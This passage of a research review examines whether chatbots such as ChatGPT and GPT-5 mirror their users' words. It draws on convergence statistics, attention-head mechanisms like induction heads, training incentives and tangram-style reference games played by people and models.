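| ChatGPT in WildChat | .442 | .068 | .213 |
| Users in WildChat | .141 | .035 | .081 |
| People in DailyDialog | .132 | .036 | −.005 |
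| People asking for help with Ubuntu | .104 | .022 | .012 |
| People giving help with Ubuntu | .103 | .020 | .011 |

ChatGPT's noun score was more than three times its users' score and more than four times that of the people giving technical support, who were doing a similar job. Users scored about the same with ChatGPT as people did with each other. The pattern held in all eight languages, with ChatGPT's noun scores ranging from .360 in Turkish to .590 in Chinese and users' scores ranging from .107 to .144.

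The direction of the gap is easier to trust than its size, because ChatGPT writes much longer turns than its users and a longer reply is more likely to contain any given word. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) reports that in a sample of longer English WildChat conversations with GPT-4o, the median user message was about 18 words and the median reply was 271.

A made-up example shows how much reply length can affect the convergence score. Suppose one conversation in ten is about files, and one partner says "file" in every turn of those conversations and never in the others. The other partner uses the word three times per 1,000 words in those conversations and once per 10,000 words in the rest. If the second partner's replies are 18 words long, the score is about 0.05. If they are 271 words long, it is about 0.48, even though the partner uses the word at the same rates.

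Blevins reports no adjustment for length, so length probably explains some of the difference between .442 and .141, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Almost every long reply contains an article, so the user's message can make little difference, yet ChatGPT still scored higher than its users on articles (.041 against .028). That difference could simply come from users who paste in code and get code back.

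The choice of nouns is a second difficulty. The English list includes "function", "file", "code" and "class". These words have synonyms in a general dictionary, but when a programmer asks why a function fails, the assistant has no other sensible word for it. The catalogue experiment, by contrast, offered a real choice between "couch" and "sofa". Some of the other lists are cruder. The Turkish one, which had no synonym filter, contains English words such as "the" and "and".

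These conversations were with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, two older models. Companies have since changed their training methods, so the figures may not hold for current assistants. The finding that ChatGPT over-converged is reasonably secure for those versions, since the experiments with replaced speakers found the same tendency in other models, but "three times as much" is not an established figure for chatbots in general.

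### Why another analysis found too little matching

Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that models match their users less than people match each other. They computed style-matching scores for English conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection with 25 different models. Both versions of ChatGPT in WildChat averaged about .68, and averages in LMSYS-Chat-1M ranged from .63 to .72. These are below the range of .83 to .94 that the scoring software's guidance gives as usual for human conversations.

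The human range is a poor basis for comparison here because it doesn't come from people answering the same messages, and Durandard and colleagues warn that scores depend on the setting. The effect of setting was strong in their other experiments, where models continuing passages from novels scored around .80, presumably because a continuation of a novel is the same kind of text as the novel. A request to a chatbot and its answer are usually different kinds of text. The request may be a terse instruction with a pasted error message, and the answer may be four paragraphs of explanation.

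They also tried to raise the score directly by adjusting one Llama model's word probabilities at each step of writing, so that it used function words at rates closer to the user's. Its score on passages from novels rose from .79 to .85, inside the human range. On WildChat requests it rose only from .56 to .61. A low score on such requests is therefore weak evidence about whether a model adapts, since this model scored low even with the adjustment.

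Directed convergence can also detect a model's movement towards a user, while style matching mostly reflects the distance that remains. Suppose negations normally make up 1% of a model's words, but rise to 1.5% with a user whose rate is 4%. The model has adapted, but its style-matching score is only 0.55 because its rate is still far from the user's. So ChatGPT could shift towards each of its users more than a person would and still write less like them than a person would.

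### Change over the course of a chat

People in the tangram game needed several rounds to settle on "the ice skater". If models entrained in the same way, we might expect their mirroring to increase as a conversation went on.

Blevins found that convergence did not grow steadily over turns. She ran 32 tests for a trend, covering nouns and function words for both users and ChatGPT in each of the eight languages. Ten showed a significant trend and only five passed a stricter threshold, with some scores rising and others falling. ChatGPT's noun convergence rose by .008 per turn in English and fell by .053 in Chinese.

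Chen and colleagues did find growth in mirroring, but by the users. They studied 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, each with at least five exchanges. For every turn, they calculated the rates of ten classes of function words, then measured how similar these rates were to those in the partner's previous turn and to those in a random turn from another conversation. The difference between the two similarities measures how much more alike partners are than strangers would be.

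That difference averaged .068 for GPT-4o and .037 for users, so here too the model matched its partner more. (ChatGPT's function-word score in the previous table is also .068, but this is a coincidence, as the scales differ.) Over the first ten turns, the model's figure did not grow, while the users' figure grew by about .004 per turn, entirely because of "I" words and "you" words.

The two results are compatible because Blevins measures how strongly each turn responds to the one before it, while Chen and colleagues measure how similar the partners have become. If someone takes one step towards a partner every turn, the steps stay the same size while the distance keeps shrinking. Blevins makes this point herself. She also averaged over nine classes of function words when testing for trends, which could easily hide a change in two kinds of pronoun.

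The users' convergence is small. Similarity rose in only 50.2% of the conversations, and conversations about coding didn't show the trend. Its cause is also unclear. Chen and colleagues note that people say "I" less as a conversation goes on, even when they talk to other people, and that GPT-4o rarely says it, so users drift towards its style. This explanation doesn't fit their design well. A user who moves towards GPT-4o's general style should also become more similar to its turns in other people's conversations, so the comparison with random turns should cancel out most of the effect.

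The pattern is clearer for models, which seem to match the user's opening message most closely. Matching in GPT-4o's first reply exceeded the random baseline by .171, and in its later replies by an average of .068. Using their own measure, Durandard and colleagues found a similar pattern in WildChat, where matching dropped between the first exchange and the second and then stayed level. Entrainment between people tends to increase over a conversation.

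For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues used recorded telephone calls between strangers. Partners' function words were less similar than those of random pairs. Healey and colleagues found a comparable pattern for grammar in everyday conversation. But half of the telephone turns had 11 words or fewer, and comparing them with typed prompts and long written answers can't isolate the effect of talking to a machine.

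### Models talking to models

Repetition can grow a great deal when models talk only to each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They measured the overlap between consecutive turns with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words two texts share in the same order. Overlap rose to between .67 and .85 for GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, and from about .13 to about .2 for Grok and Claude models. Vocabulary also became less varied as the debates went on.

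Ko and Geiping used a separate language model to estimate how similar the turns were in meaning, and this similarity stayed flat or fell. They take this as a sign that the models kept expressing different content in increasingly similar words, but some of their transcripts suggest otherwise. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite drifted into thanking each other for their inspiring commitment, turn after turn, with hardly any argument left. An automatic estimate of similarity may not reflect how little such turns contain.

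Some of the overlap may also come from models repeating themselves. When GPT-4.1 nano debated a copy of itself about phones in schools, it ended up producing near-identical versions of one paragraph about responsible citizenship. When both speakers are the same model, it is hard to tell whether a turn repeats the partner's wording or comes from a habit both copies share.

The debating models had no card to find, unlike the tangram players. Users normally add something new in each turn, such as a follow-up question or an error message, which may be why ChatGPT's mirroring does not grow comparably in WildChat.

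### What happens after the reply

None of these researchers checked whether the replies they measured were correct, but the user's next message in a chat log gives some evidence of whether the model understood. A programmer whose assistant has deleted the wrong branches, for example, will probably write something like "no, I meant the merged ones". Researchers could count such corrections and see whether they are rarer after replies that mirror the user closely. The count would miss misunderstandings that users didn't notice, as well as users who gave up without replying.

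## Why a language model repeats its user's words

A model computes every word of its reply from the whole conversation so far, so the user's words are always available for reuse. Researchers have traced some of this reuse to particular components of the network, which they can switch off to see what changes. Training partly explains why those components develop. Some designers have also built systems to mirror their users on purpose.

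### Copying from the conversation

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head weights each earlier token and passes on information mainly from those with the highest weights.

The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose a user has written "clean up the stale branches" and the reply so far is "Sure, I'll clean up the stale". If each word is one token, the model gets to "branches" like this:

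1. A head in an early layer adds to each word's internal representation a record of the word before it. The representation of "branches" now includes the fact that it followed "stale".
2. At the latest word of the reply, "stale", an induction head in a later layer finds the earlier word that followed "stale" and gives it a high weight.
3. The induction head raises the score of that word, "branches", as the next word of the reply.

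This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it doesn't depend on what "stale" means. It can also cause mistakes. Induction heads appear abruptly early in training, and Olsson and colleagues compared models' predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* just before and just after the heads appeared. The models had become better at completing the repeated name "Dursley" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

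In small models, switching off the induction heads removed much of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment with artificial token sequences. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

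A model can also become more likely to repeat a word without a matching phrase to trigger it. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave models a short text followed by an unrelated question or an unfinished sentence. The models became more likely to answer with any token from the short text, even when the text was a single random word such as "Promotion". The researchers call this effect contextual entrainment, but say the name implies no connection with lexical entrainment between people.

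The words they tested usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the short text could multiply this by 10 to 100. Most of these words would still rarely appear in an answer. The effect should matter more when two words are about equally suitable. If "delete" and "remove" were equally likely and the user's "remove" multiplied its odds by ten, the model would choose "remove" about 91% of the time. (The boost may be smaller for words that are already likely.)

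For questions about capital cities, Niu and colleagues found that mentioning an irrelevant city raised it from about 1,757th to 38th place, on average, in Llama-3.1-8B's ranking of possible next tokens. They traced most of this effect to 36 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. With those heads turned off, the city rose only to about 1,290th, and accuracy on other tasks fell slightly.

Niu and colleagues found different heads for different kinds of fact and concluded that the heads were specific to each kind. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found more overlap. They searched across 19 kinds of fact for a common set of 80 heads, and 75 of the 80 also turned up in searches limited to one kind. On average, switching off the common set more than undid the effect of the distracting facts. The model could still complete ordinary facts and learn simple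 tasks from examples.

Whole sentences also become more likely once they appear in the prompt. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) put a sentence such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in. Across six models, this made each token of the sentence about 7.5 times as likely in the answer. Switching off 2–4% of the attention heads reduced the factor to about three. Liu and Chu supplied the sentence's earlier tokens when they measured the probability of each later one, so these figures don't show that the models often repeated the sentence. But the extra sentence also affected answers that the models wrote freely. Accuracy fell from 79% to 45% for the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and from 79% to 73% for its instruction-tuned version.

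Both versions did even worse after a false statement such as "Tokyo is part of France". That result is harder to attribute to copying, because a model that answers "France" may be accepting what the user told it.

Larger models still show the effect, though in some cases less strongly. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) report in *Better and Worse with Scale* that the largest models they tested were four times as resistant to false claims as the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens. Liu and Chu found that the boost to a repeated sentence was usually somewhat smaller in larger models, except when the sentence was false.

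Earlier text also influences more than a model's choice of individual words. Blevins and colleagues connect their results with priming experiments by Arabella Sinclair, Jaap Jumelet and others, in which models tended to reuse the structure of an earlier sentence. They also cite work by Hila Gonen and colleagues on looser associations. For example, after text in which someone likes yellow, a model is more likely to describe that person as a school bus driver. These effects resemble human priming, but a different process could produce similar output.

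Most of the experiments on attention heads used artificial sequences or simple facts rather than conversations. The heads probably contribute to mirroring in chat, but the experiments don't show how much. Researchers could test this by switching off the heads in an assistant and measuring how many of the user's words still appear in its replies.

### Copying words and copying meanings

A person can copy a sentence letter by letter or remember what it means and write it out again. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a similar division in language models. Some attention heads copy the next token, as in the example above. Others, which they call concept induction heads, carry information about a whole word, even if the model has split it into several tokens.

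They found these heads by activation patching, which involves recording part of a model's internal activity on one text and inserting it while the model processes another. They patched one head at a time and checked whether this made the right token more likely. Heads that helped the model copy random tokens counted as token copiers. Heads that made the later part of a name or phrase more likely, before the model had written the first part, counted as concept copiers.

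The researchers then gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms. When they switched off the strongest concept heads in Llama-2-7b, it got worse at translation and synonyms but could still copy nonsense. Switching off the token heads instead left it able to translate but not to copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words in either case. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for a fourth, Pythia-6.9b, were less clear.

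Without 32 of its token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it had previously copied exactly. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop more compactly. Both models preserved much of the meaning, although they had lost some of their ability to reproduce the wording.

An exact echo of an ordinary English phrase therefore doesn't show how the model produced it. Even the concept heads may not capture what a user meant. A model could carry over the general meaning of "stale", or replace the word with "outdated", without working out that this programmer meant merged branches.

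### What training rewards

Language models learn to predict repetition during pretraining, because a document that has used an unusual word once is much more likely to use it again. Suppose "branches" makes up 1 in 10,000 words overall but 1 in 100 in documents that have already used it. The training penalty for a word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Each time "branches" recurs, the penalty is about 13.3 bits for a model that ignores the earlier use and about 6.6 bits for one that adjusts for it. Training therefore favours components that raise the probability of words already in the text.

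Blevins and colleagues suggest that models match the style of a conversation because many training documents have a single author, who tends to write consistently throughout. A model that learned to continue such documents might carry the user's style into its reply. They didn't test this explanation, and their results complicate it, since the models partly distinguished the two speakers' styles. A direct test would compare otherwise identical models, one trained on single-author documents and the other on documents with several authors.

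People also repeat each other's words. In MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations in which one person helps another with tasks such as booking hotels and trains, 18.1% of the words in the helper's replies also appear in the user's message. The figure was slightly higher, 20.7%, for a model trained on these conversations. Some of this overlap comes from common words and booking details.

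Preference training could increase this repetition. In a common version, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. They then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Raters might favour replies that repeat the user's words because repetition is an easily visible sign that the assistant took in the request, while checking whether the reply is correct takes longer.

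Even a slight preference among raters for replies that echo the user could make a model echo much more often. In the usual model of pairwise comparisons, the log-odds that a rater chooses one reply over another equal the difference in their rewards. If raters chose the echoing reply 55% of the time, its reward would be higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training usually also includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the original model. At the optimum, the trained model's odds of giving the echoing reply rather than the other are e^(0.2/β) times the original model's, or about seven times when β is 0.1.

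But the 55% figure is invented, and raters could just as well find echoes tedious. The gap between pretrained and instruction-tuned models is inconclusive, because tuned models repeat more names but fewer words overall, and instruction tuning can include other kinds of training. A better test would give raters and reward models pairs of replies with the same content and length, only one of which reuses the user's terms.

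### Systems designed to mirror

Some researchers have trained systems to mirror in the hope of making conversation more natural. Kumar and Dušek (2024), in *LEEETs-Dial*, started from a booking assistant based on GPT-2, a small early language model, and changed its training on MultiWOZ in three ways:

- **Weighted examples:** replies that shared more than 25% of their words with the user's message counted ten times as much in training.
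- **Keywords:** the assistant received a list of words from the user's message to reuse.
- **User-word reward:** an extra term in the training objective rewarded giving high probability to any of the user's words.

They also tried an older method that doesn't change the model's training. It generates several replies and picks the one with the most overlap. In the table, task success is the share of conversations in which the assistant offered a suitable option and gave the information requested. The last column comes from a small evaluation in which people ranked seven systems' replies for naturalness, with 1 being the best.

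| System | Reply words shared with user | Task success | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 20.7% | 65.8% | 4.18 |
| Weighted examples | 22.9% | 68.6% | 3.16 |
| Keywords | 25.8% | 66.3% | 3.25 |
| User-word reward, moderate | 23.7% | 65.3% | 4.17 |
| User-word reward, strong | 29.6% | 45.7% | Not ranked |
| Picking the reply with most overlap | 31.9% | 63.6% | 5.35 |

A little more mirroring did no harm, and the small gain in success from weighted examples is within the variation between training runs. But pushing the assistant hard towards the user's words made it fail much more often. People also ranked the system with the most overlap last, because its replies were short and less polite. Raters may reward mirroring only up to a point, if they reward it at all, though these systems differed in more than their wording.

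One of Kumar and Dušek's examples shows how easily wording is confused with accuracy. A user asks for a train to Norwich that departs at around 17:00. The original assistant replies that 49 trains "leave Norwich", while the mirroring version offers a train "departing Cambridge at 17:36". Kumar and Dušek present this as a mismatch between "depart" and "leave", but the original reply also gets the trains' direction wrong. "Leave" would have been fine in a reply about trains from Cambridge.

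Mirroring can also be increased without retraining. The word-probability adjustment that Durandard and colleagues tried takes no account of what the user wants, yet it raised style-matching scores by an average of 13.2%. Explaining the scoring formula in the prompt raised them by 7.3%. To check quality, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to another model. Average perplexity stayed at 20.1 under the adjustment, but on one of the three sets of prompts it rose from 8.5 to 14.9. Perplexity is also a poor test of an answer, since a fluent reply can be wrong.

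### Can a model copy and understand at once?

Finding a copying mechanism doesn't show that a model failed to understand, because correct interpretation also requires information from earlier in the conversation. If a programmer says "by stale, I mean merged", the model has to connect "stale" in a later request with "merged" in the earlier message. An induction head does something similar when it connects a word with what followed it earlier in the text.

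Some attention heads that copy text also help with other tasks. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that repeated random sequences and also helped to translate between English, French and German. Niu and colleagues found that a distracting sentence could help a model interpret a prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely endings for "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the main language in Russia is Russian, the most likely endings included "Spanish". The added sentence made it clearer that the answer should be the name of a language, although mentioning "Russian" also tends to make that wrong answer more likely.

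An internal test of comprehension would have to separate a phrase from the meaning the model gives it. For example, two conversations could end with the same request to clean up the stale branches, but the programmer has defined "stale" as merged in the first and as untouched since spring in the second. Researchers could patch the model's internal activity from the first conversation into the second. If that activity represents the intended meaning, the assistant in the second conversation should delete the merged branches while still calling them "stale".

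Switching off the token-copying heads should have the opposite effect. The assistant's wording should change, but it should still delete the right branches. The paraphrasing experiment by Feucht and colleagues comes closest to testing this, but keeping a sentence's general meaning is easier than working out which branches someone means.

The patch might carry only the word "merged", so the researchers would also need to patch from a conversation that mentions merged branches without defining "stale". That patch should not change which branches the assistant deletes. The results should also hold for other ambiguous phrases and after the programmer corrects the definition.

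A negative result would be harder to interpret. If switching off the copying heads led to the wrong deletions, those heads might have been carrying the programmer's definition. If it changed nothing, other heads might have taken over, since components of a transformer can often compensate for one another, as Zheng and Shi point out.

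## Reference games that test whether shared wording carries shared meaning

In a reference game, one partner describes an item and the other has to pick it out. The tangram game is the classic example. Researchers have since had AI models that accept both pictures and text play one or both roles.

As in the human experiments, the pictures have no standard names. The partner's choice of picture shows whether a description worked, which readers of chat logs can't tell. Experimenters can also delete the earlier rounds from a model's input to find out how much it relied on them, but they can't do this with a person's memory.

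*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested models with and without the history of earlier rounds. The models played the matcher, who picks out the photograph being described, in 54 recorded games where people had described the same four similar photographs six times. Without the history, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.5% in the first round to 83.8% in the last, presumably because the descriptions had turned into shorthand that an outsider couldn't follow. With the history, its accuracy reached 100%.

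But in that version each photograph kept the same letter for the whole game, so GPT-4 could have answered "B" because similar words had earlier gone with "B", without using the photographs. When Hua and Artzi reshuffled and relabelled the photographs before every description, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 91.2%, which was not a significant improvement. The number of pictures was not the difficulty, because GPT-4 did about as well as before when it received the photographs again each time under the same letters. If the labels stay the same, a high score may come from matching new descriptions to earlier ones.

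Conversation history helps models with abstract figures too. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) gave people and models descriptions from tangram games, and varied the amount, order and relevance of the earlier conversation that came with them. Without relevant context, models did better than chance but much worse than people. Relevant context improved their performance dramatically. In both studies, though, the models were interpreting names that other people had worked out, so neither tested whether a model forms such names with its own partner.

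### The pseudo-dyad control

Two partners can share words because they settled on them together or because both would have used them anyway. Pseudo-dyads, artificial pairs of speakers taken from two real conversations, help separate these explanations. *Verbal entrainment in autism spectrum disorder and first-degree relatives* uses the simplest version, which pairs speakers at random. In a reference game, however, random pairing would often compare descriptions of different figures, which alone would make the overlap low.

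Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, therefore matched the rounds before combining them. Their human data came from 42 pairs who played 3,288 rounds of a spoken tangram game. Both players saw a board of 20 coloured pieces, and one described the highlighted piece for the other to click on. After a correct choice, which earned a point, the players swapped roles. A wrong choice lost two points and prolonged the round.

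For comparison, 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies (an OpenAI model from August 2025) played 905 rounds in text. The guesser chose a piece by giving its two-letter tag instead of clicking on it. The describer was not supposed to mention the tag, and the session ended if it did.

Wang and colleagues then built the pseudo-dyads as follows:

1. They took a round from one pair, such as the fifth round of pair A, and noted its target piece.
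2. They searched another pair, B, for an unused round with the same target at nearly the same point in the game, never more than two rounds away.
3. Among those, they looked for a round with a similar number of turns and the same outcome, and relaxed these two conditions if nothing fitted.
4. They repeated this for the rest of A's rounds and for every other possible partner, then chose the partner whose matches had the highest total score. This favours partners with many matching rounds, though it can also favour looser matches, because the score adds up differences.
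5. They treated the matched rounds as one conversation and looked for descriptions that both sides had used.

Both contributors to a pseudo-dyad had played the game up to about the same point, but not with each other. If a name depends on what two partners worked out together, the contributors to a pseudo-dyad should share it less often than real partners do. The procedure produced 21 human pseudo-dyads with 204 rounds and 20 GPT-5 pseudo-dyads with 238 rounds.

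To count shared descriptions, Wang and colleagues grouped near-equivalents such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape", and ignored function words and very common words. They checked whether each turn contained at least one description that both speakers had used. About one in five turns in the real human conversations did, and the odds were 6.85 times those in the human pseudo-dyads. An odds ratio of that size would, for example, raise a rate of 3.5% to 20%. For GPT-5, the average share of such turns was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in pseudo-dyads.

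Two copies of GPT-5 thus used the same words whether or not they had played together. Nearly all of the 98% in the real games would have appeared anyway, so someone who read only those games might have mistaken it for very close coordination.

When a piece came up for the second time, people shortened their descriptions from 29 words to 15 on average, but GPT-5 went only from 72 to 69.

### Why 98% overlap is hard to interpret

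The comparison for GPT-5 leaves very little room for a difference to appear. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 tokens, and the human turns about seven. Suppose each word had a 3% chance of belonging to a shared description. A seven-word turn would then contain at least one such word about 19% of the time, and a 59-word turn about 83% of the time, even if the speakers adapted to each other in the same way.

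The GPT-5 pseudo-dyads averaged .982, so only about nine of their 508 turns would lack a shared description. That left real partners little room to do better, however much they used their history. In the statistical model, which allows for differences between pairs, the odds for real GPT-5 pairs were 1.26 times those for pseudo-dyads (95% interval .99 to 1.61). This result is compatible with either no effect of history or a modest one.

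Wang and colleagues point out that neither the people nor GPT-5 were told to be brief. They accept that this may explain GPT-5's long descriptions, but argue that it can't explain why those descriptions didn't overlap more with a real partner's, since even a wordy speaker who used the shared history should show that extra overlap. This is right in principle, but a yes-or-no count already at 98% would probably miss the difference. A better measure would be the share of each description's content words that came from the partner, or whether a speaker picks up an unusual word that only this partner has used.

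The raw counts suggest that such a measure might show a difference. Real GPT-5 pairs had about 3.4 distinct shared descriptions per round, compared with 2.2 in the pseudo-dyads. But the real games were also longer, averaging 20 rounds against 12, which gave the speakers more opportunities to use the same phrase.

Conversation length is a bigger problem for the human result. Real human conversations averaged 78 rounds and their pseudo-dyads fewer than ten, so the real partners had far more chances to use each other's words. The ratio of 6.85 is probably too high as a result. Cutting the real conversations to the same length would give a fairer estimate. Some gap would very likely remain, as there was in Garrod and Anderson's maze game.

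The matching was also stricter for GPT-5, whose pseudo-dyads always combined descriptions of exactly the same piece. Human pseudo-dyads could combine descriptions of pieces with the same outline but different colours or sizes. All the GPT-5 pairs also saw boards from a single human session. Both choices would make two unconnected descriptions more alike.

GPT-5 also had fewer chances to develop a shorthand. Every session ended when a describer mentioned a tag, so each piece came up only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people. The tangram director didn't arrive at "the ice skater" until the fourth round. GPT-5 was also the only model in the main experiment, because the two others that Wang and colleagues tried either misread the tags or kept revealing them. The control therefore gives strong reason not to treat raw overlap as evidence of a conceptual pact, but much weaker reason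 to conclude that models cannot form pacts.

### When a person plays with a model

Two copies of one model have the same vocabulary and presumably find the same likenesses in a picture. A person and a model have to bridge a larger difference. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs. (By "conventions" they mean names that a pair develops as it plays, which are closer to pacts in the sense used here.)

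Each pair saw a grid of ten human-like tangrams and took turns as director and matcher for 50 descriptions, in five blocks of ten. After each choice, both partners learned which figure was the target and which one the matcher had picked. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person. They measured word overlap between two successive descriptions of a figure as the number of different words that appeared in both, divided by the number that appeared in either.

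| Measure | Two people | Person and GPT-5 | Two copies of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first block | 81% | 54% | 56% |
| Accuracy, last block | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| Words per description, first block | 20 | Between the other two | 58 |
| Words per description, last block | 6 | About 30 | 56 |
| Overlap with previous block, at first | .23 | .23 | Highest of the three |
| Overlap with previous block, at the end | .43 | .30 | About twice the figure for people |

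The mixed pairs improved a little on every measure but finished less accurate than pairs of people had been at the start. The GPT-5 pairs overtook the people within a few blocks. Jones and colleagues take the GPT-5 pairs' low first score of 56% as a sign that the pairs built up something during the game, since two copies that simply understood each other's descriptions would have done well immediately.

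That seems right, but it doesn't settle what they built. The matcher learned the correct answer after each choice. If the director repeated most of a 58-word description, the matcher could find the earlier version in its input and choose the same figure again. It would be using the history, but perhaps only as GPT-4 could have used the fixed letters.

The partners in mixed pairs also described the figures differently. In the human pairs, 68% of descriptions were analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with only 5% in the GPT-5 pairs, which mostly described shapes and angles or mixed the two approaches. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. They had tested this prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 and adjusted it until the descriptions looked human.

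With the new prompt, the mixed pairs' descriptions stopped being significantly longer than those of human pairs, and about as many were analogies. Accuracy improved slightly over the original prompt, but both accuracy and overlap stayed well below those of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt reached high accuracy with short names.

Long descriptions were therefore not the main reason the mixed pairs struggled. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need compatible ways of seeing the figures before they can agree on names. If two copies of GPT-5 interpret the same tangram as a dancer, "leaping dancer" will work for both, but a person may see a dancer in a different tangram.

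Some of the difficulty may come from the models' vision. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, tested six image-matching models on the first message about each of twelve tangrams. The models chose the right figure between 15% and 39% of the time, compared with about 77–80% for people and 8% by chance. These models are simpler than GPT-5, but their results show that a model can fail a reference game before it has to adapt to a partner.

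### Does a speaker keep the words that worked?

Jones and colleagues also checked whether speakers reused a description more after it had succeeded. This is success-dependent reuse, and it can be measured as a difference:

overlap with the last description after a success − overlap with the last description after a failure

A cooperative director has a reason to repeat "the kneeling monk" if it led the matcher to the right figure, and a reason to try another description if the matcher picked a different one. The difference in overlap between these two cases therefore measures whether a speaker's repetition responds to evidence that the partner understood, regardless of how much the speaker repeats overall. The difference will be about zero for a speaker who repeats everything, because overlap is high in both cases, and for one who rephrases everything, because it is low in both.

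Success-dependent reuse is a useful test for models because a copying mechanism can repeat a phrase without any evidence that the phrase worked. An induction head, for example, copies a phrase the same way whether it led to the right figure or the wrong one. To show success-dependent reuse, the model also has to take account of what happened after the phrase.

People reused more names after a success than after a failure, whether their matcher was a person or GPT-5. GPT-5 did the same when its matcher was another copy of itself, but Jones and colleagues found no significant difference when its matcher was a person (p = .307). This could help explain why the mixed pairs did badly, since they would keep losing names that had worked.

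This result calls for caution because the analysis was exploratory and Jones and colleagues do not report the size of the difference. A non-significant result may also reflect an effect too small for the data to detect. Since the partners swapped roles, the previous description could have come from the person, in which case the question was whether GPT-5 would adopt its partner's words.

Differences between the figures could also produce the pattern in the other pairings, even if the speaker doesn't respond to success. Suppose half the figures are easy, with 90% success and an overlap of .6 from one description to the next, and half are hard, with 40% success and an overlap of .2. A speaker who pays no attention to outcomes will still average an overlap of about .48 after successes and .26 after failures, because most successes involve easy figures.

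This false signal could disappear when GPT-5 is paired with a person. How consistently GPT-5 describes a figure depends on how easy the figure is for GPT-5, while success depends on how easy it is for the person. If they find different figures easy, overlap and success will no longer be correlated. GPT-5 might therefore produce these results even if it responds to outcomes at least as much with people as with copies of itself.

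Comparing successes and failures on the same figure would remove much of this problem. Better still, researchers could tell the director that some successful descriptions, chosen at random, had failed. A director who responds to evidence of understanding should then change the wording. The matcher should get no feedback, because a matcher who has just learned what "the kneeling monk" refers to may well understand it next time, and the director would then have good reason to repeat a failed description.

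With the humanlike prompt, GPT-5 did reuse descriptions more after they had succeeded (p < .001), so the earlier result doesn't reflect a fixed limit of the model. But the accuracy gap remained, so reusing successful descriptions is apparently not enough if too few succeed in the first place.

### Why the studies disagree about pairs of models

Zeng and colleagues had people and copies of GPT-5.2 play a similar game with baskets, pairing them in all four combinations of director and matcher. In each of four rounds, the director described twelve baskets in order, and the matcher had to pick them out from a set that included extras. Unlike the players in Jones's game, the partners could discuss each basket for as long as they liked.

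They concluded that the model showed no ability to build common ground, even with another copy of itself. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5, but Jones and colleagues concluded that copies of GPT-5 do form conventions with one another.

| Study | Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy of model pairs | Length of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-5, low | 56% in the first block, 99% by the fourth | 58 words, then 56 |
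| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5, high | 95% overall, lower in later rounds | 72 words, then 69 at the second mention |
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-5.2, none | 92% in the first round, 77% in the fourth | 35–37 content words throughout |

Model pairs barely shortened their descriptions in any of these games unless prompted to. The teams disagree partly over definitions. Jones and colleagues count rising accuracy and consistency as evidence of a convention even if the descriptions stay long, whereas the other two teams expect partners who have a pact to need fewer words.

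The accuracy figures are harder to reconcile, but differences between the games could explain them. Jones's pairs started at 56% and the others above 90%, so Jones's pairs had much more room to improve. Jones's players also learned the right answer after every description, so they could correct a name straight away. In the basket game, players got feedback only at the end of each round.

The basket game also required the director to keep track of the order. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described baskets out of sequence or described the wrong one, which lowers the score even if both partners agree on what every basket is called. More reasoning may help. When Zeng and colleagues set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, the pairs scored 92% or 100% in the fourth round. But they ran each setting only once or twice, and accuracy still went up and down between rounds.

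The wording of the prompt may have mattered too. It described feedback from the previous round as showing "DIFFERENT baskets", although the same twelve came back in a new order. Taken literally, this gave the models good reason to ignore the names they had used before. Zeng and colleagues also tried a simpler prompt without the rules about communication, and accuracy still fell, but they do not describe removing the sentence about different baskets. Rerunning the game without that sentence would be an easy check.

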